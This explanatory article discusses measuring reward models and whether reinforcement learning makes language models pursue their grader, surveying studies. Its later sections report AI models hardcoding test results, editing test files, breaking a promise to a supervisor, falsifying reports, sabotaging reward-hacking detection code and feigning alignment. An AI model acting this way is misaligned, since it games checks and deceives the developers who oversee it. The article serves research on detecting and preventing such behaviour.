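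Reinforcement learning also requires measuring the variance of each candidate reward model's scores across the policy's outputs to the same prompt, after putting the models on a common scale. This variance should be large compared with the noise, which the developer can estimate by rescoring paraphrases of equal quality. If it isn't, dividing by the group's standard deviation will amplify the noise.

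With a trusted score for the same outputs, one number can combine accuracy and spread. By the covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, weak optimisation raises the trusted score by about

Cov(learned score, trusted score) / β.

If the wide score is also the true one, the covariance in the ibuprofen example is 0.49, so the predicted gain at β = 10 is 0.049. The exact solution gives 0.05. The approximation fails under strong optimisation, when rare outputs with mistakenly high scores matter more. The developer should therefore also inspect the highest-scoring outputs by hand.

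These measurements can rule out poor candidates but can't reliably identify the best one. To pick the best one, the developer needs to do short training runs with the policy and algorithm intended for the full run, then compare the results using a judge other than the score.

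## Does training on a score teach a model to pursue the score?

A policy can earn high scores because it has learned to do what its users want, or because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever rates the outputs, such as a reward model, a judge with a rubric or a set of tests. If the grader rewards exactly what users want, the two policies write the same outputs, so no measure of output quality can distinguish them. They behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what users want, or when the policy predicts that its outputs won't be graded.

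### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is behaviour that gets a high score in a way the designers did not want. Reward-seeking is a tendency to do what one believes the grader rewards. Either can occur without the other, as Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, illustrates with four cases:

| | Thinks about the grader | Doesn't think about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the reward | A model hardcodes the expected test results because it concludes that this will score higher | A boat in a racing game circles endlessly to collect points, with no concept of a reward |
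| Doesn't hack | A model could hardcode the results but refrains because a grader would probably catch it | A model solves the task as intended |

The bottom row is difficult for developers because both models there behave well, but the one on the left might hardcode the results if it predicted that nobody would notice.

Some models write openly about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that was asked for an odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to satisfy the grader. On tests designed to provoke such behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. Other developers' models also write about their graders.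 The study also cites a June 2026 evaluation in which the independent evaluator METR recorded a higher cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

Written reasoning is still a poor measure, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. A monitor that reads the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Testing a model by stating the grader's wishes in the prompt doesn't work well either, because capable models often recognise the test. One model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice.

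### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained the model to predict their text. The documents described what various parties wanted but never showed an AI system acting on those wishes, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

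Suppose the documents say only that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, and the model starts using them. The result would be ambiguous, because the model may be seeking reward or may have inferred that users like double quotation marks too. To separate these explanations, the researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and taught a second copy the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotation marks 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap.

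To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of coding tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to that model's training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

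They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of o3 aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The documents covered three coding style choices with no right answer. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others, including a set of ordinary programming exercises.

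A second experiment involved honesty. To finish a coding task, the model needed a restricted tool, but to get the necessary access it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
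| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, whichever side the company's leadership was on. Its 87 percent rate is close to its rate before it read any of the documents. Most of the change therefore came from the model keeping its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty, not from the fictional documents making an honest model dishonest. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often in both conditions than it had before reading the documents, perhaps because all of them discussed honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two conditions was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

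Training that rewards cheating also increased the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where they learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how much beliefs about the grader changed the models' use of a compact notation for building lists. The average gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that.

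### How strong is the evidence?

The growth over training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly from short programming tasks. Each rate comes from one fine-tuned copy. Five repeats of one setting, with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, gave final rates within 4 points of each other. The repeats shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger, but it would have to be far larger to explain a gap of 78 points.

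The gap might grow because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The flat results for pairs without the grader don't rule this out, since a model indifferent between users and EU law would show no gap however well it had absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, such as longer reasoning giving the model more chances to recall the documents, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the results. Differences in how convincingly the documents describe each party could distort the size of a gap but not its growth, because the documents were the same for every checkpoint.

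A failure to find reward-seeking is hard to interpret. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes knew a fact when asked directly but didn't use it in a task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project and the first reported attempt to repeat the study, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on Olmo. The result still counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning has this effect. Meinke, a co-author of the original study, thinks that models now become reward-seekers fairly consistently, but one run of o3 is not enough to support that claim.

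### Why might the tendency spread?

Reinforcement learning makes a habit of thought more common if outputs that involve it score higher. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a mathematical model to ask when this favours thinking about the grader. Let p be the share of outputs that involve such thinking. If the policy makes only one choice, between thinking about the grader and not doing so, the policy gradient raises the log-odds of p at the rate

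p(1 − p) · (success rate with the habit − success rate without it).

Suppose outputs that involve thinking about the grader succeed 80 percent of the time and other outputs succeed 60 percent of the time. This habit spreads at a rate of 0.05 when half of all outputs have it, but only 0.002 when 1 percent do, so a rare habit spreads slowly at first. Meanwhile, the model practices ordinary problem-solving in nearly all its outputs, and this may come to succeed just as often before the habit becomes common. In that case, the model learns to solve the tasks without thinking about the grader.

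In the post's model, the habit of thinking about the grader can win out over ordinary skill on a single type of task in two ways. It can start with a lead that ordinary skill is slow to close, or it can start level and improve faster. Training on many types of task adds a third way, because thinking about the grader on one type can make the model more likely to do so on others.

A simplified version of the model shows how much this could matter. Count the advantage in success rate, multiplied by how long it lasts, as the total push towards the habit. Suppose one type of task supplies a push of 5 before ordinary skill catches up, and each further type adds 2.5 because the habit partly carries over:

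| Share of outputs with the habit at the start | Push needed to reach 50% | Types of task needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 405 |

A habit that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many types of task. The post finds a similar pattern, a roughly straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. In simulations where the tasks differ, variety still favours reward-seeking as long as reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does.

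That proviso may not hold, because ordinary skills such as arithmetic also carry over well, as one reader of the post pointed out. Another reader noted that the post's model includes no penalty for thinking about the grader, and that a language model gains little from doing so if it still needs the ordinary skill to finish the task. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. One is that the skill a language model gains at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help it when it does think about the grader. Changing that assumption would make reward-seeking easier to learn.

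*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal account. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. Based on the simple model, this may be because the added variety leaves less practice on each type of task, so ordinary skill takes longer to catch up.

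If the prediction is right, current practice favours reward-seeking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained an open model by reinforcement learning on tasks including software engineering, mathematics, science, web search and professional office work. The model made more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, and its abilities were still improving at the end.

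The same pressures could favour other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training would favour about equally, and describes it as far from certain that any of them will arise. A reward-seeker has an advantage over a model that wants to do the task as its developers intend only where the grader rewards something other than the intended behaviour.

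### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A grader that rewards cheating can do harm beyond the task itself. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew could be cheated on. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass.

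The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Broad misbehavior that emerges from training on something narrower is called emergent misalignment.

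One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. Changing a single line of its instructions reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time. Plausibly, a model that cheats with permission is still following instructions, so it doesn't learn to act against its developers' wishes as it would without permission. In Redwood Research's terms, permission lets a well-intentioned model score nearly as well as any other.

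Inoculation has drawbacks. The model still learns to cheat, which makes it less useful, and the developer has to know in advance which kinds of cheating the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues suggesting that common remedies can leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Preventing the cheating also worked in the Anthropic study, and it avoids the first drawback.

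Punishing bad behaviour afterwards is less reliable against a reward-seeker, because the model may learn only that this grader penalises this behaviour, and may continue where it expects no penalty. The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. But if the grader rewards the right behaviour in every new case, a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly also gets full reward, so the rewards don't favour the right goal over reward-seeking.

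### Does a learned preference score have the same effect?

Højmark and colleagues count reward models as graders, but their experiments don't show whether training on a learned preference score causes reward-seeking, because the o3 run was aimed at capabilities and the grader in their documents was an automatic code grader. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and suggest that a model trained on human preferences might be most aware of its grader in conversation. No published study appears to have applied their test before and after training on a learned preference score alone.

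There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect. First, a coding task often shows how the answer will be graded, for instance by including some of the tests, and a model can gain a lot by thinking about those tests. A request for a condolence letter gives few clues about how a reward model will rate the reply. Second, a model can benefit from the usual errors in preference scores without thinking about a grader. It can become sycophantic by picking up a habit of agreeing, just as the boat picked up a habit of circling.

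A preference score, however, is less accurate than a good set of tests, so it more often rewards something other than what users want. A model that knew the score's weaknesses could exploit them deliberately. In 2025, Marks and colleagues used fictional documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then acted on those preferences. But they set out to give the model a hidden objective, so the result shows that a model can act on such knowledge, not that ordinary training on a score leads it to do so.

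The tendency could also arise on tasks with tests and then spread to other tasks. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, for example, learned from checkable tasks and a reward model in the same stage of training. If thinking about the grader carries over between tasks, as the theory assumes, a habit learned from coding tests could affect how such a model answers open-ended questions.

Preference training can also hide the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their misaligned model with ordinary RLHF on chat prompts. It then behaved well in chat tests but continued to misbehave when working as an agent. RLHF on more varied prompts worked better. Variety can help as well as harm because it favours whatever behaviour scores well across many tasks, which can be honest behaviour if every grader rewards honesty.

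### Does training on pairs avoid it?

No study seems to have measured reward-seeking before and after contrastive training, so nobody knows whether contrastive training is safer in this respect. In principle, it can still push a model toward reward-seeking. In the earlier example, outputs succeed 80 percent of the time if the model thinks about the grader and 60 percent otherwise. If a developer pairs one output of each kind and keeps only the pairs in which exactly one succeeds, the output that involves thinking about the grader is the chosen one in 73 percent of them. DPO would therefore tend to make such thinking more likely.

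Offline training might still produce less reward-seeking. If 1 percent of the outputs in its fixed dataset involve thinking about the grader, only about 2 percent of random pairs contain exactly one such output, and that share never grows. In reinforcement learning, each increase in the habit puts more examples of it into the next batch, which speeds up the next increase. Online DPO would have the same feedback because it also trains on new outputs from the model being trained. If that feedback is what makes a rare habit common, the risk depends more on whether training uses new outputs than on whether the score serves as a reward or only selects the pairs.
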